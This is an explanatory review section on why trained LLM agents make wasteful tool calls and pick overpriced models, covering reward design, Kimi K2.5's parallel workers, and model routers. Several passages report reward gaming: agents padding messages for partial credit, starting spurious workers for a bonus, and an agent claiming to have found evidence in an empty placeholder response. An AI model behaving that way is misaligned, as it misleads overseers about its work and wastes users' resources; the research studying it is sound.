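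Hindsight can also make a call look better than it was. If the planner opens a random file and happens to find the missing invoice, the judge will count the call as necessary, even though it was unlikely to help.

The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) ranks the evidence that a call contributed to the outcome. The weakest is a sign of progress, such as a completed subtask. Stronger evidence comes from tracing whether information from the call reached the answer, which is close to what Ye and colleagues' judge did. The strongest comes from removing the call, rerunning the rest of the trajectory and comparing the results. A rerun can be impossible if the web has changed or the agent has done something irreversible. The comparison can also mislead when two calls check the same fact, because removing either one changes nothing, though removing both might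 change the outcome.

Even a perfect rerun would show that the bakery's unsuccessful search contributed nothing. To find out whether searching was a good decision, researchers would have to compare many attempts in which an agent with the same information did or did not search. This is particularly important for hard tasks, which Liu and Li note require a lot of exploration and checking. Near-identical calls at the end of a stuck run are easier to judge because, after several have returned the same result, the agent has little reason to expect the next to differ.

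## Training experiments: planners rewarded only for success or activity

Training experiments can help explain why an agent learned to make wasted calls, which trajectories alone don't show, because researchers can change the reward and see how the number of calls changes. Under a success-only reward, calls carry no penalty, so by the break-even rule even a tiny gain in success justifies one. Other rewards increase with activity itself, such as sending messages or starting workers, so a planner can get a higher reward by making calls that don't help with the task.

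### Tool calls under a success-only reward

Zeng and colleagues tracked tool use while training Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on examples, then trained it on mathematics problems with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The reward depended only on the final answer. A model could call a Python interpreter in up to 16 turns per attempt.

During training, the 7-billion-parameter model's tool use on AIME competition problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8 turns per problem. The smallest model's tool use also rose rapidly.

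Zeng and colleagues judged whether this was excessive by estimating the most calls that a correct answer needed. They ran each fine-tuned model 1,024 times per problem before reinforcement learning, took the highest number of calls among the correct attempts, and averaged this over the problems. Reinforcement learning pushed the models above this bound. This suggests waste but doesn't prove it, because a trained model may use more calls to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

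Changing the reward gave stronger evidence. Zeng and colleagues took the two larger models after success-only training and trained them further with a penalty for tool calls. A wrong answer scored −1, and a correct one scored +1 minus 0.05 per call, so a correct answer with 16 calls still earned 0.2. Before normalisation, a first call is worth making under this reward if it raises the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points. Even this small penalty cut the 7-billion-parameter model's tool turns from 6.83 to 2.77 during training. The table gives accuracy and calls per question in the final tests.

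| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 60.7%, 1.5 calls | 10.4%, 1.4 calls | 2.9%, 1.5 calls |
| 7B, success-only reward | 92.3%, 2.2 calls | 40.0%, 4.5 calls | 23.3%, 8.6 calls |
| 7B, then charged for calls | 92.4%, 0.3 calls | 35.8%, 2.3 calls | 24.2%, 2.5 calls |
| 32B, original | 91.4%, 1.0 calls | 23.3%, 1.4 calls | 15.0%, 1.4 calls |
| 32B, success-only reward | 94.1%, 0.5 calls | 56.9%, 3.2 calls | 54.7%, 4.1 calls |
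| 32B, then charged for calls | 94.9%, 0.1 calls | 59.2%, 1.5 calls | 53.3%, 1.7 calls |

On average across the three tests, the penalty cut the smaller model's calls from 5.1 to 1.7 and lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points. The larger model's calls fell by more than half, and its accuracy rose by less than a point.

The results are clearest for school mathematics, where the penalty on calls eliminated nearly all of the smaller model's calls on 1,319 questions without reducing its accuracy. The AIME sets have only 30 problems each, so the 4.2-point drop on AIME 2024 is little more than one problem. Across the two AIME sets, success-only training had added about five calls per problem, and the penalty removed about four of them. Most of the added calls were therefore unnecessary, but the sets are too small to rule out a real loss of a few points on hard problems.

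Training only for success does not always raise the number of calls. The larger model halved its calls on school mathematics, perhaps because it became better at solving these questions on its own.

When Zeng and colleagues added the penalty, they also doubled the group size from 16 to 32 attempts. In a separate experiment, they varied the group size together with the randomness of the model's output, and the smaller model made about five calls per question at every setting. They present these runs as tests of the penalised reward, which would conflict with the 1.7 calls in the main result. If the runs instead used the success-only reward, they would support the main result by showing that larger groups alone do not reduce calls.

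Training models to prefer attempts with fewer calls had a similar effect. Zeng and colleagues paired attempts at the same school mathematics question, one with few calls and one with many, and trained models to prefer the first. For ReTool-32B, which had already been trained with rewards only for success, calls per GSM8K question fell from 2.5 to 0.5 and accuracy rose from 87.3% to 94.2%. Some of the accuracy gain may have come from extra practice on the benchmark's own training questions. If the calls themselves had been lowering accuracy, the lack of a penalty on calls cannot fully explain their overuse, because the break-even rule still requires each call to improve the chance of success.

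These experiments, too, used only a Python interpreter on mathematics problems, so the results may not apply to search engines or other tools. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) makes the same diagnosis. Its method uses a second model to judge each call and penalises the unnecessary ones. It doesn't reward necessary calls, because that could encourage calls for their own sake.

### Rewards that pay for activity

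Developers still have reasons to reward activity. A single score at the end of a long task gives the model little guidance, and a model that never tries a tool cannot learn to use it. Many training methods therefore add smaller rewards during the task.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys how these rewards fail in teams of agents. Agents learn to send more or longer messages to collect partial credit when a judge scores each message, and they make redundant tool calls when each successful call earns a reward.

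Suppose the bakery's planner gets a reward of 0.1 times the judge's score, which ranges from 0 to 1, for each message it sends to a worker. One clear instruction that scores 0.9 adds 0.09 to the reward. Splitting it into four vaguer messages that score 0.5 each adds 0.20, although the worker gets no more information. Rewarding the average score instead would remove the gain from splitting, but the planner could then raise its reward by leaving out a useful message that would score below the average of the others.

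Reducing the message reward may not help under group-relative training. If all the attempts in a group succeed, or all fail, their rewards differ only in the message scores. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes the effect of the message reward's size, as it does with a cost penalty, and the attempt with the most padding gets the highest advantage. Giving the message reward only to successful attempts prevents this when the whole group fails, but not when the whole group succeeds.

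Zhang reports padding in systems where agents debate, but does not say how much it adds to the cost. One method in the survey rewards agents for resolving the debate, and two others make the reward for tool calls depend on the task's outcome.

Rewards for following a reference solution have the same weakness. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) trains agents partly on coverage, the share of reference steps that their calls match. An extra call can raise coverage but never lower it, so an unsure agent does best by trying everything. The method therefore also penalises calls beyond a budget based on the reference solution. Without this penalty, results across three benchmarks fell by about 9 points in total, so the penalty improved performance as well as limiting calls.

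Activity rewards can still help early in training. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) studied models that inspect images with tools such as cropping. A bonus for successful tool use rapidly increased calls, but raising tool use to 100% brought only marginal gains. Practice with tools could help training even when the finished model rarely used them, so a temporary bonus might be enough.

A badly designed reward can also eliminate tool use. The original reward for *S1-VL* (2026), a model for scientific images, gave full marks for tool use to attempts that made no calls. These attempts also avoided a check on whether the model had processed a cropped image correctly, so high scores were easier to get without tools, and the model stopped using them. Replacing the reward for making no calls with a bonus for making at least one stopped the collapse. The bonus is the same for one call as for ten,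 so it does not encourage calls beyond the first, but it still rewards a call on questions that need none.

### Kimi K2.5 and the reward for parallel work

The same two risks arise when a planner learns to delegate. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes how the company trained a planner to divide a task among workers that run in parallel. According to Kimi's announcement, the model can use up to 100 workers and 1,500 tool calls. Moonshot trained only the planner, using fixed copies of earlier versions of the model as workers and treating their reports like any other tool output.

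The planner's reward has three parts:

reward = task result + λ₁ × reward for starting workers + λ₂ × share of subtasks finished.

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are weights on bonuses, unlike the cost penalty λ.

The bonus for starting workers is meant to prevent serial collapse, in which the planner does everything itself. Collapse can happen even when delegation is not penalised, because a planner that has not yet learned to divide a task well may do better alone. If it then stops delegating, it gets no practice at dividing tasks.

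But a planner can collect this bonus by starting many workers without dividing the task in a meaningful way, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The bonus for finished subtasks makes this harder because a worker has to complete something, but a planner could still hand out trivial subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced the weights of both bonuses to zero during training, so that by the end only the task result counted.

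Moonshot also changed how it counted steps. A limit on total steps would give the planner no credit for working in parallel, so the company used critical steps:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (planner's steps + steps of the slowest worker in that stage).

Suppose the bakery's planner has to get 24 invoices opened, a worker takes one step to open each invoice, and the planner takes one step to start the workers.

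| Division of the work | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| One worker opens all 24 | 25 | 25 |
| Four workers open six each | 7 | 25 |
| One worker opens 18, three open two each | 19 | 25 |
| Four workers open six each, ten more take two useless steps each | 7 | 45 |

The measure favours an even division of the work. According to Kimi's announcement, extra subtasks help only if they shorten the critical path. But they don't worsen the score if they finish before the slowest worker. The ten useless workers leave the critical steps at 7, but the company still pays for them. If each reads 10,000 tokens at its first step and 12,000 at its second, together they read 220,000 tokens, which costs $2.20 at $10 per million tokens without caching.

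Critical steps therefore measure waiting time, not total cost. Moonshot used a token budget elsewhere in the model's training, but the planner's reward has no term for the tokens its workers use. Once the bonuses have reached zero, an unnecessary worker neither raises nor lowers the planner's reward, just as an unnecessary tool call doesn't affect a success-only reward. If a bonus taught the planner to start too many workers, that habit could therefore persist after the bonus is gone.

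The system performed better with its workers. Its score rose from 72.7% to 79.0% on WideSearch, a benchmark that requires collecting many separate facts, and from 60.6% to 78.4% on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online. But a single agent that discarded old material when its context grew too long reached 74.9% on BrowseComp, so much of that gain did not require parallel workers. The workers also let the system do more work in total, since each could take up to 100 steps.

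In wide searches, the parallel system matched a single agent's performance with between a third and less than a quarter of the critical steps. Total cost could rise or fall, because several workers with short histories can reread less text than one worker with a long history, but each also has to read its own instructions.

During training, accuracy and the number of parallel workers rose together. The extra workers may have improved accuracy, or the planner may have improved for other reasons while adding workers because it wasn't penalised for them. Training it again without the bonus for finished subtasks, or without reducing the weights, would help distinguish these explanations. Zhang notes that Moonshot has not published enough detail or comparisons of this kind for others to reproduce the method.

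Moonshot created training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources. Starting many workers is sensible for these tasks, but a planner that learned mainly from them might delegate small tasks too readily, although the published results do not test this.

### Searches that do not inform the answer

Even without a reward for each search, an agent can also learn to call tools and then reason without relying on what they return. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking in *Proof-of-Use*. The agent still earns a high reward by giving correct answers and formatting its tool calls properly.

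Ma and colleagues retrained a research agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools. The reward covered only the answer and the format. The trained agent sent 94.6% of its calls to web search, which returns titles, addresses and short extracts, and 3.2% to the browser, which reads the pages. It therefore rarely looked beyond the extracts. With the larger set of tools, it did worse than the original on five of seven question sets, as judged by another model.

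These percentages show which tools the agent chose, not whether its searches were unnecessary. The extracts may often have been enough. A more direct test replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next check. Ma and colleagues report seeing this consistently, but they give an example and no rate. The placeholder is also unlike normal search results. The test therefore shows the agent could claim evidence it did not have, but not how often it ignored real evidence.

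Their own training method requires the agent to say, after each response, whether it was helpful and which passages it used. The reward is the average of three scores:

- The citation score is 1 at a step if the verdict and the cited passages fit together, and −1 otherwise, averaged over the steps.
- The evidence score tests whether the verdict depends on the passages. If the agent found them helpful, the program replaces them with irrelevant text and rewards a fall in the agent's confidence that they help. If it found them unhelpful, the program inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise.
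- The answer score at first mainly rewards agreement with the cited evidence. As the agent improves, it shifts towards rewarding correct answers.

An agent trained this way beat the retrained DeepResearcher on all seven question sets, scoring 67.2% against 61.7% on HotpotQA. When given the placeholder, it reported that it had found nothing relevant and tried another tool. The agent had first learned from GPT-5's trajectories, but after that stage alone it scored only 45.5% on HotpotQA, so copying GPT-5 does not explain the gain.

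The method makes searching merely for show harder, but it does not discourage unnecessary searches. Once training reaches the stage where the answer score depends almost entirely on correctness, a correct answer without any calls earns about 1/3, because the citation and evidence scores are zero. A correct answer after a properly cited search earns about 2/3, even if the evidence score is zero. A wrong answer after such a search earns about 1/3, as much as a correct answer without calls.

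The agent therefore has a strong incentive to search even when it could answer correctly without searching. This is reasonable if the user wants sources, but it would encourage tool overuse if the user only wants a cheap, correct answer. Searches beyond the first do not automatically raise the reward, because the citation score is an average.

### Why training does not remove useless calls

Even a success-only reward should discourage calls that make answers worse. But these calls are hard to identify during training because every call in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a useless call can be reinforced when it appears alongside a useful one.

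Suppose half of the bakery planner's attempts look for invoices in a second folder and also ask another worker to repeat the calculation. The other half do neither. Finding the missing invoices raises the success rate from 40% to 80%, while repeating the calculation changes nothing. The average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so in a large group both calls get an average advantage of

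(0.8 − 0.6) / 0.49 ≈ +0.41.

Training reinforces the repeated calculation as strongly as the search. It can separate their effects only if some attempts include one call without the other. If the repeated calculation occurred independently of everything that affects success, its average advantage would be zero, so training would not systematically reinforce or remove it.

Zhang argues that in longer trajectories, a single final reward covers more decisions, so the contribution of each one is harder to distinguish from noise. For example, if a call lowers the success rate from 70% to 69%, a standard statistical test would need about 33,000 attempts with the call and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A drop from 70% to 60% would require about 350 of each. Training can combine evidence from many tasks, which helps the planner learn general habits but does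 not tell it whether one particular check was worthwhile.

Most of the academic methods in Zhang's survey trained on trajectories of up to about 100 decisions, whereas those in Kimi's systems reportedly reach thousands. The methods may therefore be less effective in large systems than their results on short trajectories suggest. Zhang also found no surveyed method that explicitly trains a planner to decide when to stop.

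Comparing attempts is also a poor way to tell whether an extra worker helped. When the planner starts one, nobody observes what would have happened from the same point without it, and other attempts without the worker have different histories. For instance, a planner might call for help mainly when the work is going badly. Attempts with an extra worker would then fail more often than the rest, even if the worker improved the planner's chances each time.

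*E³-Orch* compares the possible choices at a decision by rerunning trajectories from the same history with different choices. *COLLATOR* (2026) trains a planner that specifies a whole team in advance, and compares two specifications that differ in only one field. Both methods reduce confounding from different histories, but they require additional runs, and random variation in a worker's behaviour can still affect the result.

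Moonshot froze the workers, so only the planner learned. Whether the final answer is correct does not show how well each worker did, so training the workers too could reward or punish them for each other's results. Freezing them avoids this, but it does not show which workers the planner needed.

Even a perfect comparison would not make a planner economical unless the comparison included cost. *E³-Orch* compares the costs of branches that share a history, and *COLLATOR* uses an efficiency bonus that shrinks as the team becomes larger or more complicated.

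### When heavy use is the right behaviour

Frequent calls can be justified when mistakes have serious consequences, because even a small gain in success may then be worthwhile. A planner rewarded only for success makes the same calls when mistakes matter little. It has correctly learned the objective it was given, and the developer can change its behaviour by adding a penalty for calls to the reward.

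When a planner starts workers that raise its reward without improving the task result, the problem is what the reward measures. A penalty on calls may not solve this. If starting a worker earns a bonus of 0.05 and incurs a penalty of 0.03, the planner still gains 0.02 from a useless worker. The developer has to remove the bonus or tie it to something that helps the task.

Developers can often tell the two cases apart by removing the calls and measuring success again. If success falls, the calls were serving the objective, though they may not have been worth the expense. If success does not change but an activity score falls, the agent was probably exploiting the score. The smaller model's calls on school mathematics do not fit either case well, because they had no measurable benefit and the model was not rewarded for activity. They may have become more common because they occurred alongside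 useful calls in training, or because the model overestimated how much the interpreter would help.

Early in training, Moonshot wanted its planner to start workers even when they did not yet improve the result, because the planner could not otherwise discover which tasks benefit from being divided. In the finished system, however, a worker that does not improve the result or save time only adds cost.

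## Tests of model selectors: why they choose stronger models than they need

An agent system can overpay for models even when every call is necessary. This is easiest to study in model selectors that send each question to a single model, because only the price of the call can vary.

In *When Routing Collapses*, Lai and Ye (2026) tested such selectors on RouterBench, a collection of recorded answers and costs for 11 models on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and code. They gradually raised the limit on spending per question. Once the limit allowed GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model in the pool, the selectors sent it nearly every question. A selector with perfect knowledge of the results could have obtained the best available answer every time while using GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of the questions.

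### How often a cheaper equal exists

In a revised version of the paper, retitled *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai and Ye call a model acceptable for a question if its score is at or very near the best available. A selector overpays when it picks an acceptable model although a cheaper acceptable one was within the budget. The overpayment rate is therefore a product:

overpayment rate = chance that a cheaper equal exists × chance that the selector picks the more expensive model when one does.

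They measured this with no spending limit for Jev 1.14, a commercial model built for choosing among options. The last column is the second column divided by the first.

| Benchmark | A cheaper equal exists | Jev overpaid | Jev overpaid when a cheaper equal existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 94.7% | 79.1% | 83% |
| MMR-Bench (questions with images) | 93.2% | 70.0% | 75% |
| RouterEval (a much larger pool of models) | 97.0% | 72.1% | 74% |
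| MixInstruct (answers with quality scores) | 14.2% | 2.6% | 18% |

Jev received each model's results on 32 similar questions but no prices, so its input gave no reason to choose a cheaper model. However, supplying prices does not always lower costs. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026), an untrained selector that received costs and examples solved more problems but used 24% more tokens.

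MixInstruct differs from the other benchmarks mainly in using a continuous score, and two models rarely get exactly the same one. The other benchmarks mostly mark answers right or wrong, so all correct answers count as equal. For MixInstruct, Lai and Ye treated scores within 0.005 of each other as equal. With no tolerance, a cheaper model with an equal score existed for only 0.5% of questions, compared with 44.4% at a tolerance of 0.02.

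These rates also depend on hindsight. Suppose a cheap model answers 60% of questions correctly and an expensive one 90%, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 54% of the questions, so a selector that always picks the expensive model overpays at least that often. But if the selector cannot predict from a question whether the cheap model will succeed, it cannot avoid overpaying without losing correct answers. The overpayment rate is therefore an upper limit on how often better selection could save money without losing quality, and the achievable saving may be much smaller.

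### Why ties go to the expensive model

In the first version of their paper, Lai and Ye attributed the overuse of stronger models to small prediction errors. The two best models had the same score on 94.9% of RouterBench questions, so a tiny error in a selector's predictions could change which one it picked. When Lai and Ye added random noise to the true scores, GPT-4's share of the questions rose. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) repeats this explanation.

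But random errors alone should favour the cheaper of two equal models as often as the more expensive one. The noise test was probably misleading because it started from a noise-free ideal selector, which gives every tie to the cheapest model. Adding noise spreads the ties across all the tied models, which raises GPT-4's share without favouring it over the others.

In the revised version, Lai and Ye tested this by measuring how often the more expensive of two equally good models got the higher score under three conditions: with random noise added, with noise and a small fixed bonus for models that had done well in training, and with noise and the same bonuses shuffled among the models.

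| Condition | RouterBench | MMR-Bench | RouterEval | MixInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.6% |
| Bonus for strong models | 79.3% | 78.1% | 68.4% | 73.9% |
| Shuffled bonuses | 48.7% | 49.2% | 50.1% | 50.2% |

A preference for expensive models appeared only when bonuses went to strong models. Noise did not produce it, and neither did bonuses of the same size given to random models.

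A small bonus for the expensive model can decide most ties if the errors in the selector's scores are also small. Suppose the scores of two equal models each have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the expensive model has a bonus of 0.01. The selector then picks the expensive model 76% of the time. If the errors halve and the bonus stays the same, it picks the expensive model 92% of the time. Greater precision on individual questions can therefore make overpayment worse.

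To see whether real selectors have such a bonus, Lai and Ye split their scores into two parts:

score of a model on a question = the model's average score over all questions + an adjustment for this question.

They then let each part choose on its own. The table again gives the share of ties that went to the more expensive model.

| How the selector learns | Full score | Average only | Adjustment only |
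|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts each model's score | 97.6% | 98.6% | 46.0% |
| Copies results from similar questions | 78.8% | 94.8% | 47.7% |
| Learns to rank the models | 81.6% | 92.6% | 49.4% |
| Learns to name the best model | 53.0% | 56.6% | 48.4% |

In the first three types, the preference comes from the fixed part. The adjustments for individual questions are close to neutral between equals.

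Ordinary training can easily produce this bias. Suppose a strong model answers 80% of questions correctly and a cheap one 60%, and the strong model solves everything that the cheap one does. A selector that cannot tell the questions apart minimises its average squared error by predicting 0.8 for the strong model and 0.6 for the cheap one every time. It then sends all the questions to the strong model, although only 20% of them need it. Its predictions are right on average and useful when the models differ on a question, but they wrongly favour the strong model when both would do equally well.

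Lai and Ye also ruled out two other explanations. The selectors still favoured the strongest model on the questions they had trained on, so the cause was not just a failure to generalise. Replacing predicted costs with true costs made little difference, so errors in the cost predictions were not the main cause.

The part of a selector's choice that does not depend on the question need not favour an expensive model. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a selector that takes cost into account. When its developers removed all information about the question, it always picked DeepSeek-chat, a cheap model. With that information, it sent about 32% of the questions to DeepSeek-chat and the rest to the other nine models.

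A bias towards cheap models can reduce accuracy by far more than the savings justify. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the smallest model was the correct choice for 79% of the questions in one test set, and the trained selectors picked it almost every time. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the selectors reached 39% accuracy, while perfect selection from the same pool of models would have reached about 83%.

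### Using price to break near-ties

Lai and Ye's remedy, EquiRouter, learns from pairs of models. If one model did better on a question, training raises its score relative to the other. If they did equally well, training favours the cheaper one. The loss for each pair is

loss = log(1 + e^−(score of the preferred model − score of the other)).

The loss is large when the selector ranks the pair in the wrong order. By contrast, a selector trained to predict each model's score has the same target for two equally good models, so its training doesn't teach it to rank the cheaper one higher.

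In the first version of the paper, EquiRouter matched GPT-4's overall performance on RouterBench at 77% of GPT-4's cost, compared with 94% for the best earlier selector. Replacing the pairwise loss with ordinary score prediction raised EquiRouter's cost to 96% of GPT-4's, so most of the saving depended on the pairwise loss.

The revised version reports a smaller saving. With a different training set-up, EquiRouter needed an average of 90% of GPT-4's cost on RouterBench over five runs. On MMR-Bench it needed 87% of the best single model's cost. The figures were 78% on RouterEval and 96% on MixInstruct, but these two benchmarks estimate cost from model size, so they do not measure savings in money.

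EquiRouter's lead also depends on how much training data the selectors have. The main RouterBench test used 40% of the questions for training. When 60% were used, EquiRouter needed 92% of GPT-4's cost and two rivals needed less, the better of them 89%. When 80% were used, EquiRouter and its closest rival both needed about 88%. On MMR-Bench, EquiRouter kept a clear lead with the larger training set, at 80% against 87%.

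On MixInstruct, Lai and Ye varied how close two models' scores had to be for the cheaper model to be preferred. When the scores had to be exactly equal, EquiRouter matched the best single model's quality and saved 2.7% of the cost. A tolerance of 0.005 raised the saving to 3.8%, and 0.01 raised it to 5.3%. At 0.02, EquiRouter could no longer match the best single model's quality.

The tolerance is a crude way to trade quality against money. The training favours the cheaper model, even when the saving is a fraction of a cent, unless the quality gap exceeds the tolerance, in which case it favours the better model at any price within the budget. EquiRouter therefore reduces overpayment when models are nearly equal in quality, but deciding whether a real improvement is worth its price still requires the break-even rule and a value for success.

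The size of the RouterBench savings is a poor guide to what a buyer could save today, because its pool is old. It includes GPT-4 and WizardLM-13B, both from 2023, and the prices and abilities of cheap models have changed greatly since then. Selectors also favour strong models in newer pools. On MMR-Bench, whose pool includes GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two selectors almost always picked the strongest model, and two others sent more than 80% of the questions to the top two.

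### A planner trained with no price

Selectors can also be trained by reinforcement learning. Zhang, Feng and You (2025), in *Router-R1*, trained a planner with 3 billion parameters to answer questions with up to four calls to other models. It could choose among six models, the smallest with 7 billion parameters. *SkillOrchestra* (2026) later found that this planner sent 98.02% of its calls to one of them, LLaMA-3.1-70B, and less than 1% to each of the others.

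*SkillOrchestra* presents this as a weakness of planners trained by reinforcement learning, but the reward offers a simpler explanation. Apart from a penalty for badly formatted output, it is

reward = (1 − α) × correctness + α × cheapness,

where cheapness falls with the price and length of the called models' answers. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues set α to 0, so the planner received no penalty for using an expensive model. *SkillOrchestra* does not say which version it tested, but the accuracy it reports for Router-R1 matches the α = 0 version on all seven sets of questions. The 98% figure is therefore evidence of what a planner learns when calls are free, and it does not show that a planner would ignore a price.

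Some of the spending was avoidable. With α at 0.6, average accuracy on four of the question sets stayed at about 39%, while the cost of the called models fell by 14%.

*SkillOrchestra* compares its own method with Router-R1. The method estimates how well each model performs particular skills, subtracts a weighted cost, and picks the model with the highest result. It sent 45% of calls to Mixtral-8x22B, 26% to Qwen2.5-7B and only 15% to LLaMA-3.1-70B. On these tests it was both more accurate and cheaper than Router-R1, with average accuracy of 47.4% at a cost of 38.4 cents, against 41.6% at 51.8 cents. However, it learned from examples of all seven question sets, while Router-R1 trained on only two, so better model choice may not explain the whole gap.

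Heavy use of one model can also be economical. In a separate test with search tools, *SkillOrchestra* sent every search call to Qwen3-32B, the cheapest model available for search, and had the highest accuracy in the comparison. In the same test, the trained planner from *ToolOrchestra* sent 97.9% of its answering calls to GPT-5, which shows that training that accounts for price does not always prevent heavy use of an expensive model.

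### Learning without seeing the cheaper model's answer

A company that uses a selector normally sees only the chosen model's answer, so it does not learn whether a cheaper model would have succeeded. In *RouterWorld*, Li, Emelin and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects selectors that choose among seven open models, using waiting time as the cost. They trained each selector twice, once with every model's result on each question and once with the result of a single randomly chosen model.

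With less information, the selectors chose slower, more accurate models more often, and their accuracy rose by an average of 24.7 percentage points. Avenger, which ranks models by their results on groups of similar questions, was the most extreme case. Its accuracy rose from 45.9% to 89.1% because it sent every question to the largest model. It picked the fastest correct model on 9.1% of questions, down from 32.4%.

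The switch from complete to single results also changed how Avenger ranked models. With complete results, it used a score that combined correctness and speed, but with single results it used correctness alone, because the combined score needs every model's result. As with Router-R1, the scoring therefore rewarded accuracy and did not penalise the choice of an expensive model.

Many users would prefer Avenger's behaviour, which *RouterWorld* treats as a failure. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the largest model takes about 21 seconds and the fastest about 4. Even if Avenger had previously used only the fastest model, the change would add 17 seconds per question for 43 percentage points of accuracy, or about 39 seconds of waiting per extra correct answer. That is too slow for spoken conversation, the intended use in *RouterWorld*, but acceptable for most office work.

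### When the strongest model is also the cheapest

In a task with many steps, the price of one call can be a poor guide to the cost of the whole task, because a stronger model may plan better and finish in fewer steps. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a simulated home, Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B took a median of 18 steps, compared with 50 for GPT-OSS-20B.

Qwen3-235B takes about 2.3 seconds to begin an answer and 19 milliseconds for each further token, while GPT-OSS-20B takes 1.1 seconds and 4 milliseconds, respectively. At these speeds, 18 steps with the larger model take less time than 50 with the smaller one if each step produces fewer than about 120 tokens.

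Fewer steps can also save money, because the model processes its whole history again at each step. Suppose each model starts with 2,000 tokens and every step adds 500. A stronger model that finishes in 18 steps reads 112,500 input tokens, while a weaker one that takes 50 steps reads 712,500. The stronger model's input bill would be lower even at six times the price per token. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the two input bills would be equal when the stronger model's price is about 4.6 times the weaker one's.

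Li and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the largest model can be both the most accurate and the most efficient, which would make always choosing it sensible. Most of the other models also finished ALFWorld tasks in about 15 to 18 steps. GPT-OSS-20B was an exception, and its median of 50 steps may reflect a step limit. Across the three agent benchmarks, Qwen3-235B had the longest median time per task of the six models, at 16.4 seconds. It also succeeded most often, on 60% of tasks, while the fastest model took 0.6 seconds and succeeded on 23%.

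In a smaller pool of three models, always choosing Qwen3-235B succeeded on 68% of tasks, while the best trained selectors reached about 78% and also picked the fastest successful model more often. Some tasks evidently suited the other models better, and the selectors could partly identify them.

A developer can check whether heavy use of one model is wasteful by running each model alone several times on the same tasks and comparing success rates and total costs, including failed attempts. If the strongest model succeeds most often and costs least on every recognisable kind of task, always choosing it is right. If a cheaper model does as well on some kinds, the developer can then test on new tasks whether a selector can identify those kinds in advance. A selector that cannot identify them will save money only by accepting more failures.

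The same applies to a single call within a longer task, where the comparison has to include everything that follows. Suppose the bakery's planner can pay 30 cents for an expensive worker to total the invoices correctly in one call. A cheap worker costs 5 cents per call but makes so many mistakes that the planner needs eight calls, so it costs 10 cents more overall. If both workers can read the date on one invoice correctly the first time, using the expensive one for that job wastes 25 cents.

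## Training experiments: charging an agent for its tool calls

A fixed penalty per call doesn't account for how many calls a task needs. Zeng and colleagues deducted 0.05 per call on mathematics problems. At that rate, an agent answering a research question that needs ten calls would lose half its reward even if it wasted none. Later methods therefore try to penalise only calls beyond the number the task requires. If a method sets that number too low, the agent learns to skip calls it needs, and in the worst case it stops calling tools altogether.

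### The shortest correct attempt as a yardstick

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, introduce OTC-PO, which has the agent attempt each task several times and compares the number of tool calls in each attempt with the fewest in any correct attempt. The method cut the calls of Qwen models by up to 68.3% at about the same accuracy. The paper also reports a gain of up to 215.4% in tool productivity, the number of correct answers per call. This is nearly the same result, since 68.3% fewer calls at equal accuracy means 1/(1 − 0.683) ≈ 3.15 times as many correct answers per call, a gain of about 215%.

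Later comparisons were less favourable. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared OTC-PO with success-only training and its own method, ParetoPO. The table gives accuracy and calls per question for 7-billion-parameter models.

| Training | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 82.2%, 2.2 calls | 49.9%, 2.8 calls | 39.9%, 1.7 calls |
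| OTC-PO | 81.0%, 1.5 calls | 46.1%, 1.2 calls | 44.4%, 1.0 calls |
| ParetoPO | 84.6%, 1.2 calls | 52.2%, 0.9 calls | 50.1%, 0.9 calls |

OTC-PO lost some accuracy on the two mathematics benchmarks, where the tool was a Python interpreter. On Natural Questions, where the tool was a search engine, OTC-PO used fewer calls and was more accurate than success-only training. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports a larger drop in accuracy for OTC-PO, 14.2%, on a smaller model, but it gives two different call limits for the OTC-PO runs, so the comparison may be unfair.

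The yardstick can mislead when a lucky guess sets it. Several later methods use the same comparison in the form

tool score = e^(−α × (calls − fewest calls in a correct attempt)),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose α is 1 and the reward is this score for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. Four attempts at a question make three searches each, and three of them succeed. Four others guess, and one succeeds. The lucky guess brings the fewest calls down to zero, so it earns 1 while each successful search earns e^(−3), or 0.05. The mean reward is 0.14. All three successful searches fall below it and get negative advantages, so training favours guessing although searching succeeded three times as often.

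### A separate signal for efficiency

*Act Wisely* keeps success and cost apart until the last step. Its accuracy advantage compares all the attempts in a group as usual. Its efficiency advantage compares only the correct ones, using the reward

tool reward = 1 / (number of calls + 1),

and is zero if fewer than two attempts are correct. Training then adds the two signals, with a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0.15 on efficiency.

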